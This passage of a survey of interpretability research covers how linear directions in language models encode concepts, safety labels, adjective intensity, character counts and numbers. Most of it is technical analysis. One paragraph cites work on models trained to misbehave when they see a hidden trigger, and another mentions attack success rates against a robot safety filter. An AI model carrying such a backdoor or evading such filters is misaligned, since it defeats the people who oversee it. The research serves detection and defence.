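Several of these were claims about model families or sizes, and they failed when Henry enlarged or repeated the measurements, so family differences based on a few models deserve little confidence. Pythia-160M, a small model, favoured the later layers on 59% of concepts at first but on only 29% when remeasured with the same number of pairs, and the cause is unknown.

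### Changing the wording

The direction found for a concept can also change with the sentences used to find it. Wen, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *SAFE-Dict* while building a safety filter for robots. The filter works on vision-language-action models, which take an image and an instruction and produce actions, and on related models that plan for robots. It uses one direction for each concept, such as "knife" or "gasoline", and weakens the dangerous ones when their combined strength passes a threshold.

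Each concept's direction was the first principal component (PC1) of last-layer activations on many robot instructions that mention the concept. Directions were computed separately for different families of instruction templates. For "knife", the instructions in one family were to move the knife somewhere, in another to pick it up, and in another to interact with it. Directions for the same concept had a substantially higher cosine across templates than directions for different concepts had within one template. Filters built from two of the template families also performed about equally well. Attacks succeeded 8.1% of the time with one and 8.7% with the other, and the task completion rates were 75.6% and 74.9%.

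This is a fairly easy test of stability. Every sentence for "knife" contains the word "knife", so the directions could agree because they respond to that word. On an ordinal scale, each level has its own words, and a direction has to capture what connects them. The templates are also all short commands to a robot, so they differ less from one another than a command differs from a question or a story.

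PC1 may also capture something other than the intended concept. If every sentence mentions a knife, the largest variation among them may come from the verb or the location. Wen and colleagues found some evidence against this when they ranked new examples by the strength of each direction. On average, 88% of the top ten involved the right concept, compared with 26% for random directions. But both this ranking and the filter ignore the sign of the score, because PC1 has no fixed sign. Two templates could give opposite directions for "knife" without affecting the filter, but the same change of sign would reverse a size scale.

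### Changing the model by further training

Developers usually train a base model further before releasing it as a chatbot or a reasoning model. The resulting model keeps the base model's layers and number of coordinates, so a researcher can apply a probe trained on the base model to it without fitting a map. Tsatsos (2026) tested whether such a probe still works in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*.

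The study used four base models, three from the Qwen2.5 family and one from Llama 3.1. Each had two successors, the developer's own chat model and a distilled model that DeepSeek had made by training the base on about 800,000 samples prepared with its R1 reasoning model. The probes were logistic regressions (linear probes for yes-or-no labels) that predicted whether a prompt was unsafe.

Their training data came from XSTest, a set of 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts that share alarming words, such as "kill" in killing a Python process and killing a person. In each of eight rounds, Tsatsos held out one or two related types of safe prompt with their unsafe counterparts and chose the layer using only the remaining prompts. The base model's probe then scored the held-out prompts at that layer in the base model and, unchanged, in each successor.

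The table gives the AUC, the probability that a random unsafe prompt scores above a random safe one. Each angle is between the base model's difference-of-means direction and its successor's.

| Base model | AUC in base | Angle, distilled | AUC, distilled | Angle, chat | AUC, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 34.9° | 0.875 | 33.6° | 0.872 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | 35.1° | 0.897 | 24.2° | 0.925 |
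| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 31.2° | 0.903 | 17.4° | 0.926 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 30.5° | 0.942 | 17.1° | 0.938 |

The direction turned by 17 to 35 degrees, but the AUC never fell by more than 0.011. On OR-Bench, whose prompts the probes had not trained on, the AUC changed by between −0.015 and +0.053. Small losses remain possible, since the uncertainty interval for one distilled model extends to −0.045 on XSTest.

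Before measuring the angles, Tsatsos divided each coordinate by its standard deviation in the base model. Without this step, the cosine for the 7B maths model ranged from 0.63 to 0.99 across the eight rounds, because a few coordinates with very large values dominated it. The cosines in *Geometric Evolution Maps* come from unscaled activations, so a few large coordinates may dominate them too.

### Why the probes survive

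Part of the explanation is that 35 degrees isn't very far. Suppose that safe and unsafe prompts form two equally round clouds, and let d′ be the distance between their averages divided by their spread. Then

AUC = Φ(d′/√2)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Turning the direction by an angle θ multiplies d′ by cos θ. A probe trained directly on the distilled Llama model has an AUC of 0.930, which gives a d′ of 2.09. Multiplying by cos 35.1° reduces it to 1.71 and the AUC to 0.886. The transferred probe actually scored 0.897.

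In all four distilled models, the transferred probe kept 88–98% of the separation, more than the 82–86% this calculation predicts. This may be because a probe responds only to movement along its own weights. If distillation shifts the two averages apart in a perpendicular direction, the measured angle grows while the probe's scores stay the same. Tsatsos treats the higher retention as an exploratory finding, and the chat models didn't show it consistently.

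Probes trained on the distilled models themselves beat the transferred ones by 0.006 to 0.033, so turning does seem to reduce the transferred probes' performance. Comparing a transferred probe only with its performance in the base model hides this loss, because safe and unsafe prompts are slightly easier to tell apart in the distilled models.

To see whether the safety direction turned unusually far, Tsatsos built 38 other directions from unrelated labels, such as whether a prompt begins with "How" or is longer than the median. Under distillation, most turned about as far as the safety direction, and the length direction turned further in every model. The angle therefore probably reflects a broad change in the activations and is weak evidence of a change specific to safety. Other kinds of training may turn the safety direction much less. In a preliminary run with models trained by reinforcement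 learning alone, its cosine with the original direction was at least 0.999.

### Order survives better than thresholds

The OR-Bench results come a little closer to testing a scale, because the prompts fall into three groups: ordinary instructions, harmless requests that sound dangerous, and toxic requests. At its default threshold, the probe in the four base models flagged 0–3% of the first group, 29–42% of the second and 59–81% of the third. The order was the same in every model, although the probe had been trained only on safe and unsafe labels. Tsatsos concludes that the probe partly measures how harmful a prompt appears. The prompts' wording may account for much of this pattern. A classifier given only the text separated the second group from the third with an AUC of 0.640, only slightly below the Llama probe's 0.669.

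After transfer to the distilled models, the same probes flagged 38–68% of the harmless requests that sound dangerous, up from 29–42%. Yet the AUC for distinguishing these requests from toxic ones changed by at most 0.042 in any model. This is consistent with distillation raising most scores together, as a new prompt template can.

All of these successors inherited their coordinates from the base model. Tsatsos cites work by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, who trained models to misbehave when they saw a trigger and found directions that detected it. The directions worked across models with different hidden goals only if the models shared a base model. Moving a direction between base models takes a fitted map, like the ones Sadeghi and Becker used for truthfulness and sentiment.

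## Adjective intensity: from "good" to "awesome", from "tiny" to "gigantic"

Most of the directions discussed so far came from concepts with only two labelled levels. Adjective scales have more, so they can also test whether a direction puts the middle levels in the right order. In 2020, Garí Soler and Apidianaki ranked adjectives with BERT, a Google model from 2018 that learned by filling in missing words. They used a twelve-layer version, which is tiny by current standards, but they already tested their direction on words they had not used to build it.

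### An intensity vector in BERT

They worked with half-scales, each running from a mild adjective to an extreme one. The full scale of quality, from "horrible" through "bad" and "good" to "awesome", splits into one half from "bad" to "horrible" and another from "good" to "awesome". The half-scales came from three existing datasets with human judgements of the adjectives' order. DeMelo has 87 half-scales and 548 pairs of adjectives, Crowd has 79 and 330, and Wilkinson has 21 and 61.

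For each half-scale, they took ten sentences from a collection of web text and put every adjective on the scale into each one. Within each sentence, they subtracted BERT's activation for the mildest word from its activation for the most extreme word. They averaged these differences over the ten sentences to get one vector per scale, then averaged over all the scales in a dataset to get a single intensity vector. They ranked new adjectives by their cosine similarity to this vector. Cosine similarity divides by the length of the adjective's activation, which a projection does not, but a plain dot product gave very similar rankings.

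The vector was built from one dataset and used to rank the adjectives in another. Any scale whose mildest or most extreme word also appeared in the test dataset was left out when building the vector. The table gives the percentage of adjective pairs that each method ordered correctly. The BERT figures come from the best layer in each case.

| Vector or baseline | DeMelo | Crowd | Wilkinson |
|---|---|---|---|
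| BERT, from DeMelo | – | 73.9 | 91.8 |
| BERT, from Crowd | 64.6 | – | 86.9 |
| BERT, from Wilkinson | 58.4 | 70.6 | – |
| BERT, "awesome" minus "good" | 65.3 | 70.9 | – |
| BERT, "horrible" minus "bad" | 61.1 | 64.8 | – |
| word2vec (one fixed vector per word), best other dataset | 63.3 | 65.7 | 80.3 |
| Rarer word is more intense | 57.5 | 60.6 | 75.4 |
| Word with fewer senses is more intense | 49.3 | 65.8 | 72.1 |

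So a direction averaged over many unrelated scales can order words on a scale that wasn't used to compute it, such as "damp", "moist" and "wet", but how well this works varies by dataset. The Wilkinson vector beat word frequency by ten points on Crowd but by less than one on DeMelo. DeMelo is harder partly because 44% of its scales contain ties, and a continuous score almost never produces a tie.

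The DeMelo vector beat the frequency baseline by 13 points on Crowd and 16 on Wilkinson, which suggests it captures more than word frequency.

A vector built from one pair of words did almost as well as one built from a whole dataset, but the choice of pair mattered. On Crowd, the vector from "bad" to "horrible" did worse than counting the senses of each word. Garí Soler and Apidianaki suggest that BERT represents positive words better because they are more frequent, but they admit that this doesn't explain why word2vec did better with the negative pair.

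They also tested the vectors on 123 indirect answers, such as "It was a great ad" in reply to "Was it a good ad?" The best vector's accuracy was 74.0%, compared with 69.1% for always guessing yes. This result adds little evidence, because the difference is six questions and the vector was the best of twelve BERT vectors.

An intensity vector represents how extreme an adjective is, not the size it describes. "Tiny" and "gigantic" are each the extreme word on their half-scale, so a perfect intensity vector would put both at one end and "small" and "big" at the other. Ordering the full scale from "tiny" to "gigantic" takes a different direction, and the BERT study left full scales for later work.

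### Other layers, sentences and languages

Garí Soler and Apidianaki computed a new vector at every layer, so their comparison of layers is a refit test. With the vector "awesome" minus "good", accuracy improved after layer 3 and peaked in one of the last four layers.

They also picked the best layer using the test scores, which inflates the BERT figures somewhat, since the baselines had no layers to choose from. The best layer isn't well determined either. The DeMelo vector scored 91.8% on Wilkinson at layer 6, or 56 of 61 pairs correct. A follow-up paper, *Scalar Adjective Identification and Multilingual Ranking* (Garí Soler and Apidianaki, 2021), reported the same 91.8% at layer 10, this time leaving out the last fragment of words that BERT splits into fragments.

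The choice of sentences mattered less. The 2020 study used photo captions and random web sentences as well as the web sentences selected to suit every adjective on a scale. Across the three sets, the DeMelo vector's accuracy varied by only 0.9 points on Crowd and 1.6 on Wilkinson. The Crowd vector's accuracy on Wilkinson varied more, from 83.6% to 90.2%, but that is a difference of only four pairs. Results were worse with a single sentence per scale than with an average over ten.

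Changing the language had a larger effect. The follow-up translated the DeMelo and Wilkinson scales into French, Spanish and Greek and rebuilt the vector from each language's words for "perfect" and "good", using a separate BERT for each. On the DeMelo scales, accuracy was 65.1% in English, 65.8% in Spanish, 61.0% in French and 56.4% in Greek. The best layer was 9 in English and Spanish, 3 in French and 2 in Greek. In Greek, ranking words by frequency alone was more accurate than using the vector, at 59.6%.

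Multilingual BERT, one of the models in the follow-up, handles all four languages in the same activation space. The study could therefore have run a much stronger test by using an unchanged English vector to rank Greek adjectives, but here too it built a new vector for each language.

### Larger models and 34 templates

Lin, Altshuler and Pierrehumbert (2024), in *Probing Large Language Models for Scalar Adjective Lexical Semantics and Scalar Diversity*, tested eight models, from BERT to GPT-4. They applied the vector method only to two sizes of BERT and two of RoBERTa, a later model of the same type. Besides placing each adjective in a sentence, they tried giving the model the whole half-scale as a bare list, such as "good great wonderful awesome", and averaged over ten shuffled orders. The table shows how well the DeMelo vector ranked the adjectives in Crowd.

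| Model | Pairs correct, sentences (%) | Pairs correct, bare list (%) |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 73.5 | 70.6 |
| BERT-large | 73.1 | 72.7 |
| RoBERTa-base | 64.5 | 74.8 |
| RoBERTa-large | 68.2 | 75.2 |

With sentences, BERT looks clearly better than RoBERTa, and both RoBERTa models score below fastText (68.5%), which gives each word one fixed vector. With bare lists, RoBERTa does better than BERT, so the ranking of these two families depends on the prompt format. The two formats may also test different abilities. In a list, the activation for "good" can reflect the presence of "awesome" beside it, whereas in a sentence it has to encode the intensity of "good" alone.

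Lin and colleagues tested the larger models with 34 templates in which the order of two adjectives matters, such as "good but not awesome". They checked whether the model assigned the phrase a higher probability than the reverse, "awesome but not good". They asked GPT-4 directly which phrase was more natural. They did not look for directions in these models.

The choice of template made a large difference. BERT-base got 77.0% of the Wilkinson pairs right with the template that worked best on that dataset, but 62.3% when Lin and colleagues chose the template using the other two datasets. Flan-T5-xl, a Google model with about 3 billion parameters, fell from 86.9% to 75.4% with the same change. GPT-4 scored 85.2% on Wilkinson and 73.9% on Crowd with a template that had worked well for other models. BERT-base got only 53.9% on Crowd even with its best template, 20 points below the result from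 its activations, so a direction can recover an order that hardly shows in the probabilities a model gives to phrases.

*Language Models Learn Constructional Semantics, Not To Mention Syntax* (Scivetti, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) reports a behavioural test of 36 models, using sentences such as "I couldn't lift a tiny rock, let alone a huge one". A reader who understands "let alone" can infer that the tiny rock is easier to lift. The test measures whether replacing "or" with "let alone" raises the probability of a sentence stating this inference relative to one stating the opposite. Some models with fewer than 400 million parameters passed, but models trained on about as much text as a person encounters did not. Passing requires some sensitivity to the order of the two adjectives, which a model could have without storing size along a line.

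### Sizes, digits and months in Qwen

Singh looked for a full scale from "tiny" to "gigantic" inside Qwen2.5-1.5B, and did the same for the digits 0 to 9 and the twelve months. The main measure was the correlation between an item's rank and its position on a principal component. This is an ordinary correlation, not a Spearman one, so uneven spacing lowers it even when the order is perfect.

The digits had a correlation of about 0.81 on the second component, while the first component mostly separated 0 from the other digits. The months reached only 0.41. The prose gives no coefficient for the size adjectives, and its descriptions of them conflict. It first says that digits are recovered "most cleanly" and sizes "moderately", but later describes sizes as the tightest ordering and ranks them above digits. The study is therefore poor evidence on whether adjectives or digits form the better line.

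If the components were unrelated to rank, the best of the three Singh searched would reach 0.81 for ten items only about 1% of the time, so the digit result is unlikely to be due to chance. For twelve items, the best of the three would reach 0.41 nearly half the time.

Singh reads the weak result for months as a sign that the calendar is a cycle, with December next to January. This is plausible, but the correlation would also be low if the months had no ordered arrangement. Twelve points spaced evenly around a circle have a correlation with rank of up to 0.79 along the best direction in the circle's plane. If the circle filled two of the three components searched, the better of those two would have a correlation of at least 0.56. The reported correlation is 0.41, so the months don't seem to form a clean circle in those components.

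The correlations stayed roughly flat from early to late layers, but the components were again refit at every layer. The flatness is also less surprising because Singh gave the model each item on its own. Later layers had no context to add and could have just preserved an order already present in the token embeddings. Results varied more across layers for a linear probe that had to predict each item's rank from the others. For digits, its R² fell below zero in some middle layers, which is worse than guessing the average rank every time. Singh attributes this to 0 being an outlier.

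The study has no lexical baseline for the adjectives. Rare words are more likely to split into several tokens, and Singh averaged over those tokens, so a component could partly separate common words from rare ones. Singh also did not vary the prompt or the model.

Singh also compared the probe directions for the three scales and found cosines below 0.2 in absolute value at every layer. Singh concluded that each scale has its own axis and that the model has no general direction for order. The evidence is weak, because probes fitted to only ten or twelve items each in a 1,536-dimensional space could be nearly perpendicular even if the scales shared an axis. A transfer test would be more informative, and the BERT vectors passed one between adjective scales. Singh's three scales are much less alike, so both findings could be right.

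### Why training might produce an evenly spaced line

Singh's main experiment used a much smaller model, a one-layer transformer that learned a hidden order of 10, 15 or 20 items. It was trained only on comparisons between neighbours and then tested on distant items. In the 15-item run, the correlation between rank and position on PC1 was 0.96 when accuracy on distant pairs peaked. Both the accuracy and the linear arrangement of items deteriorated with further training, so the ordinal direction was temporary in this model.

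To explain the line, Singh analyses a simplified problem. Each item i has a vector hᵢ, and the model reads its score off a fixed direction w of length 1:

sᵢ = w · hᵢ

Each item must score at least γ above the one before it, so sᵢ₊₁ − sᵢ ≥ γ. Weight decay (a training penalty on large weights) pushes training toward the solution that meets this constraint with the smallest Σ‖hᵢ‖².

A vector's component perpendicular to w adds to this penalty without changing the scores, so the best solution puts every item on one line.

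Next, suppose that one gap is wider than γ. Move all the items above it down slightly and all the items below it up slightly, keeping the average fixed. The gap is still wide enough, and the sum of squared scores has fallen, so the original arrangement was not the best one. (Singh describes this move as widening the gap. It narrows it, but the conclusion holds.) In the best solution every gap is exactly γ, and centring the line on zero gives, for N items numbered from 0,

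sᵢ = γ(i − (N − 1)/2)

With five items and γ = 1, the scores are −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, and the penalty is 10.

In the trained model, however, the end items lay further out than even spacing predicts. Singh argues that the same account explains this, because an end item has only one neighbour constraining it while an interior item has two, so the ends can drift outward with little added penalty. This doesn't follow, because the end items already have only one neighbour in the problem as stated, and its solution is evenly spaced. Moving the ends of the five-item line to −2.5 and 2.5 satisfies every constraint but raises the penalty from 10 to 14.5. Moving an item outward by a given distance adds the most penalty at the ends, because the penalty grows with the square of the distance from zero.

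A better explanation may be that real training doesn't impose strict constraints. It trades errors on the comparisons against the size of the weights. Cheng and Lippl (2026), in *A mathematical theory of balancing relational generalization and memorization*, solve a model of this kind. In its simplest form, the scores minimise

Σ(sᵢ₊₁ − sᵢ − 1)² + μΣsᵢ²

where μ sets the strength of the penalty. Setting the derivative for an interior item to zero gives

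(sᵢ₊₁ − sᵢ) − (sᵢ − sᵢ₋₁) = μsᵢ

The gaps therefore widen from the middle of the line toward both ends. The penalty pulls the whole line inward but compresses the middle most, so the ends look stretched.

The full solution for n items, numbered from 1 at the top, is

rⱼ ∝ sinh(((n + 1)/2 − j)λ), with cosh λ = (1 + 1/c)/(1 − α)

Here c is large when the penalty is weak, and α measures how much the model treats a pair of items as a single unit rather than two separate ones. The items are evenly spaced along the line only in the limit where α is zero and the penalty vanishes. Cheng and Lippl give α as about 0.15 for a simple network with one hidden layer. With seven items and a vanishing penalty, that value makes the outermost gap 2.2 times the innermost. Singh's transformer has a different architecture and loss, so this is only a possible explanation.

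End items are further from the others on average, even when the spacing is equal, which makes their comparisons easier. Better performance on them would therefore not show that the line is stretched. *Relational reasoning and inductive bias in transformers and large language models* (2025) reports better performance on end items in another transformer trained on neighbouring pairs.

### Ten intensity words, five numbers

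None of these experiments shows a model using an intensity direction. The closest is Cho's *Continuous Interpretive Steering for Scalar Diversity* (2026), on the related question of how strongly a weak word such as "some" suggests "not all". Cho built one direction from 121 word pairs in each of four open models and added it to activations. Adding the same amount everywhere erased the original ranking of the pairs by how strongly they favoured the "not all" reading. But Cho shifted activations already extracted from the models, so the experiment could not show whether the direction changes what a model writes.

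Tabach (2026), in *Does Slightly Mean Somewhat?*, measured a model's output directly, using adverbs of degree. Tabach gave Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, the instruction "Architects should spend [WORD] more time on innovation" and asked it to set the percentage of time. The study arranged ten words in six tiers, from "slightly" to "drastically", and tested each word 30 times.

The ten words produced only five different medians. "Slightly", "marginally", "somewhat" and "mildly" all gave 50%, "moderately" gave 45%, and the stronger words gave 60%, 65% or 70%. The Spearman correlation between tier and output was 0.845. Tabach suggests that "moderately" gave the lowest median because the model interpreted it as a call for restraint.

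The order depended heavily on the rest of the prompt. When the instruction also gave the current percentage, the correlation was above 0.91 if that percentage was 0–10%. At 75%, every word had a median of 80%, and the correlation was about zero. At 89%, the weaker words still produced small increases, but "considerably", "substantially" and "significantly" produced no change in any of their 30 runs.

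Tabach chose the ranking of the words without checking it against human judgements, and people might also treat "slightly" and "somewhat" as equivalent. The experiment had no version of the instruction without an intensity word, so 50% could be the model's default response to any request for more. Because the model's activations aren't public, the experiment can't show where the distinctions disappear. The model may represent "slightly" and "somewhat" at different points on a line and still round both to 50%.

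## Numbers, counts and positions: order that can be read but does not lie on a line

Numbers have a clear order, whereas people may disagree about whether "huge" is bigger than "enormous". Numbers also allow much longer scales than adjectives. Singh's isolated digits in Qwen2.5-1.5B had only ten levels, while a model that follows a fixed line width may have to distinguish 150 levels. On scales like these, a linear probe can often recover the order well even though the levels lie on a curve or spread over several dimensions.

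### Counting characters in a line

Emails, source code and scanned articles often break their lines at a fixed width. To predict the next line break, a model has to track how many characters have passed since the last one. Gurnee and colleagues studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024, does this. A linear probe on the activations after layer 1 predicted the count with an R² of 0.985, where 1 is perfect. If the counts were spread evenly from 1 to 150, the typical error would be about five characters.

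The counts nevertheless don't lie on a line. When Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activations for each count, the 150 averages formed a twisting curve, and it took six principal components to capture 95% of their variance. Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, found a simpler curve in Llama-3.1-8B, where three components captured 96.8%. As the count grows, this curve circles in two of the components and rises almost steadily in the third, like a corkscrew. The corkscrew's axis is an ordinal direction, but it is only one of the three dimensions.

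Gurnee and colleagues give two reasons why a curve works better than a line. The first is that a line places some counts far from zero, and very large activations cause problems for transformers, which rescale activations between layers. On a line centred on zero, 150 counts spaced one unit apart extend 74.5 units in each direction. On a circle with the same gap between neighbours, every count is only 24 units from the centre, and extra dimensions let the curve bend further and bring the counts even closer.

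The second reason is that the model has to compare the count with the line width. In each layer, several attention heads work side by side, and each makes such comparisons with a dot product. If count i and width k were points on one line, their dot product would be proportional to

i × k

which simply grows with both numbers and has no peak where they are close. If they sit at angles θᵢ and θₖ on a circle, the head can turn the count by a fixed angle φ, and the dot product becomes

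cos(θᵢ + φ − θₖ)

which is largest when the width exceeds the count by a fixed amount. Gurnee and colleagues found heads that do roughly this. In one of them, the cosine between the best-matching count and width vectors was almost 1, compared with about 0.25 in the residual stream. So a direction that orders the counts in the residual stream may not order them inside a head, because the head turns the curve in order to use it.

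The model uses these dimensions. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced an activation's position in the six-dimensional space with the average position for another count, Haiku changed its prediction about whether to break the line. Todd and colleagues removed the three main components at layer 5 of Llama-3.1-8B, and its errors in placing line breaks rose sharply, while removing three random dimensions had little or no effect. Neither experiment changed the steadily rising axis alone, so they don't show whether that axis matters more than the circular part.

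In *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, Sinii and Balagansky (2026) repeated the probing in seven open models, using lines of up to 150 characters. The last column of the table shows what share of the variance among the count averages the first three components capture.

| Model | Best layer | Probe R² | Three components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 11 | 0.868 | 93.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 5 | 0.852 | 95.3% |
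| Llama-3.1-8B | 5 | 0.791 | 97.1% |
| Pythia-160M | 3 | 0.744 | 95.4% |
| Pythia-410M | 6 | 0.724 | 97.4% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 18 | 0.491 | 98.2% |
| GPT-2 | 6 | 0.363 | 78.8% |

The curve therefore appears in several model families, but the best layer varies from 3 to 18. How well a probe reads the count is also a poor guide to how well the model uses it. Gemma-3 models put 64–75% of line breaks in the right place, although the probe on Gemma-3-4B was one of the weakest. Pythia-160M placed only 36% correctly, although its probe scored much better.

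Small differences in the table may not mean much. Todd and colleagues also found that layer 5 was best for Llama-3.1-8B, but their probe had an R² of 0.86 instead of 0.791. They left out counts below 20 and used different documents. Both studies refitted the probe at every layer, so neither shows whether one direction works throughout a model.

### Brackets, indentation, tables and magnitude

Bassi and Tomar looked for similar curves on shorter scales in Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-4B. The scales were the number of brackets around a token (0–10), the indentation of Python code (0–5), the row and column of a table cell, and the magnitude of numbers in ordinary text. They measured magnitude by power of ten, so 50 is at level 1 and 5,000 at level 3.

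The table gives the best test score at any layer, measured as R² for magnitude and accuracy for every other scale. The last column gives the number of principal components needed to capture 90% of the variance among the level averages.

| Scale | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen3-4B | Components |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table column | 0.983 | 0.996 | 0.992 | 1 |
| Indentation | 0.943 | 0.947 | 0.944 | 2–3 |
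| Table row | 0.746 | 0.821 | 0.803 | 1–4 |
| Bracket depth | 0.538 | 0.525 | 0.573 | 1 |
| Magnitude | 0.536 | 0.549 | 0.688 | 4–5 |

The accuracies come from classifiers with separate weights for each level, which can succeed even if the levels are in no order. The near-perfect scores for table columns therefore show that the models distinguish the columns, but not that the columns lie along an ordinal direction. Only the magnitude probe had to put all its levels on one line.

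Two of the probes also overfitted badly. The bracket probe was at least 99% accurate on its training tokens but only 53–57% accurate on new ones (chance is 9%). Bassi and Tomar suspect it learned which bracket characters tended to go with which depths. The magnitude probe had a training R² above 0.93 in every model, but in Gemma-2-9B its best test score came from layer 0, and its test scores at deeper layers were negative.

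A feature that needs only one component isn't necessarily ordered either. In Gemma-2-2B, the averages for bracket depths 2 to 10 point in almost the same direction, while the average for depth 0 differs from them. The main component may therefore mostly separate tokens inside brackets from tokens outside them, a yes-or-no feature.

The number of components also changes with depth in Qwen. The first component's share of the variance ranges across layers from 46% to 98% for indentation and from 37% to 95% for magnitude. In the Gemma models it never exceeds 64% for indentation or 52% for magnitude. Qwen's share for indentation jumps to nearly 100% in the middle layers. The jump could be a real change of shape, or a few very large coordinates could be dominating the variance, as Tsatsos found they did with cosines in another Qwen model.

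To see which features make up the representation of magnitude, Bassi and Tomar used sparse autoencoders, which express each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. The autoencoders were available only for the Gemma models. At each of four layers, they examined the 20 dictionary features whose average strength varied most with the level. For magnitude, 6 to 12 of the 20 were selective, meaning their peak was more than three times their average. None was monotonic (steadily rising or falling with magnitude) at any layer in either model. The other scales they examined had one to five monotonic features at the layers where selectivity was highest.

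A probe can still recover magnitude by giving more weight to a feature that peaks at thousands than to one that peaks at hundreds. The order would then come from the probe's weights, a possibility Gurnee and Tegmark also raised for their map.

### Heads that keep or scramble the order

Bassi and Tomar also measured what each attention head does to the arrangement of levels. A head multiplies every activation by its own query matrix, which can move the levels closer together or further apart. Let d be the list of distances between all pairs of level averages before this step, and d′ the same list after it. Then

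twist = 1 − corr(d, d′)

A head that halves every distance has a twist of 0, while one that pulls levels 1 and 5 together and pushes 1 and 2 apart has a higher twist. The ordinality score is the Spearman correlation, ignoring sign, between the levels and their positions on the first principal component after the head's transformation. A head can therefore have a high twist and still keep the levels in order.

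The largest twist in Qwen was 0.803 for indentation and 0.724 for magnitude. In the two Gemma models, it was 0.214 and 0.331 for indentation, and 0.210 and 0.288 for magnitude. The paper describes the difference as 4–10 times, but these figures give 2.4–3.8 times. Qwen's high-twist heads for indentation had ordinality scores of at least 0.77, while those for magnitude scored at most 0.23. Similar amounts of rearrangement in one model can therefore affect the order of two scales very differently.

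The contrast is suggestive, but with only six indentation levels, about one random ordering in ten would reach 0.77, ascending or descending. Heads in the same layer also work on the same averages, so several high scores are not independent evidence. A low score shows only that the first component doesn't follow magnitude, and another direction still could.

Bassi and Tomar then replaced each token's position along the three main components with that of a token at a different level. In Qwen, the accuracy of the indentation probe fell by 0.519 from 0.901, while the same swap along three random directions changed it by only 0.001. This tests whether a probe can still decode the level, not whether the model behaves differently. A large drop is also expected, because the level averages differ most along these components.

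### From decimal to scientific notation

A number's size doesn't depend on how someone writes it, so a general direction for size should put 580 above 5.7 × 10². Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026), in *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, tested this in seven open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They trained linear probes to predict the logarithm of a number from the activation of its last token.

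In Mistral-7B, a probe trained on both decimals and scientific notation had an R² above 0.998. But R² dropped to 0.56 when a probe trained only on decimals was tested on scientific notation, and to 0.34 when a probe trained only on scientific notation was tested on decimals.

The probes didn't necessarily lose the order to the same extent as their R² fell, because R² also falls when all the predictions shift up or down together, which leaves the order unchanged. An R² of 0.56 requires a correlation of at least 0.75 between predicted and true values, and 0.34 requires at least 0.58, so both probes still tended to score larger numbers higher.

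The mixed probe may have found one direction shared by both notations, or it may have added two separate ones. If decimals vary in size along a direction u and numbers in scientific notation along a perpendicular direction v, then u + v orders both, because moving along either u or v raises the probe's score. Yuchi and colleagues point out that their single-notation probes were underdetermined, since many directions fit the data for one notation and only some of them also fit the other.

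The best layer also depends on the notation. For scientific notation and for the mixed data, the best probes were near the top of the model, whereas Bassi and Tomar's best layer for magnitude in ordinary text was layer 2 in Qwen3-4B. One likely reason is that the model has to combine the leading digits with the exponent in a number like 5.7 × 10², which takes several layers. Different models and labels could also explain the gap.

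Probes did even worse on real text. The best Mistral probe had an R² of 0.51 on scientific papers, even though it was trained on other papers. Numbers in papers can be dates, measurements, equation labels and much else, and Yuchi and colleagues suggest that models may represent these roles in different subspaces.

Even on the artificial data, the order was only approximate. When two numbers differed by less than about 15%, comparing their predicted sizes was no better than guessing. A separate probe, trained at the end of the question to classify which number was larger, was 93.5–98.9% accurate, but the models answered correctly only 50–70% of the time. Much of the information these probes read evidently doesn't affect the models' answers.

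### Waves that models share

Number tokens also have a more exact code, which Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, compared across eight models from the OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Phi 4 families. The code consists of waves. For a wave with period T, the number n has the coordinates

(cos(2πn/T), sin(2πn/T))

so counting upwards moves the point around a circle, and it returns to the start after T steps. With a period of 10, for example, 3, 13 and 23 share a point, and the circle records the last digit. Several periods together can identify a number exactly.

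Štefánik and colleagues broke each model's number embeddings down into waves and ranked the frequencies by strength. The same 63 frequencies were strongest in every model. The result looks slightly neater than it is because they chose 63 as the largest cutoff with perfect agreement, but random word fragments showed much less agreement at the same cutoff. They also compared the pattern of similarities among number tokens across models. In every pair of models, this pattern matched better than the one for random fragments, though some Phi models matched less well than the others.

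Two models can have the same periods and similarities but no ordinal direction in common. Rotating a space changes neither property, so their circles can lie in completely different planes. A circle is also a poor source of order within one model. For a circle with a period of 10, scores along the best possible direction have a correlation of 0.80 with the true values of the digits 0 to 9. The correlation drops to 0.08 for the numbers 0 to 99, because every group of ten goes round the same circle.

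A longer wave can restore the order. With a period of 200, the numbers 0 to 99 cover just under half a circle, and their first coordinate falls steadily from 1 to almost −1. A linear probe can also add up many short waves to approximate a rising line, so it may find a good ordinal direction over the numbers it was trained on even if each wave repeatedly rises and falls. Outside that range, the same combination could put numbers in the wrong order.

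To read the waves directly, Štefánik and colleagues designed a probe that predicts a value from 0 to 999 using sine functions with learned frequencies. They tested it on numbers left out of training. In Llama 3.2 1B, a probe trained on one layer worked well on most other layers without refitting, but not on the first and last. In six models, probes trained on all layers but one were close to 100% accurate on the missing layer when it was an intermediate layer. This is much stronger evidence of stability across layers than refitting a probe at each layer would give, but it is evidence that a set of waves is stable rather than a single direction.

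Changing the text affected probe performance more than changing the layer did. Probes trained on ordinary sentences also worked on artificial arithmetic prompts, but probes trained on arithmetic prompts did poorly on ordinary sentences, probably because they had fitted details of a narrow prompt format, like the single-notation probes for Mistral.

### When the line fails and the wave transfers

Todd and colleagues compared linear probes and wave probes within one model, Llama-3.1-8B. They fitted both on plain addition and applied them to questions such as "What month is four months after June?" The linear probes failed to read the starting month and the number of months to add, while the wave probes transferred reasonably well.

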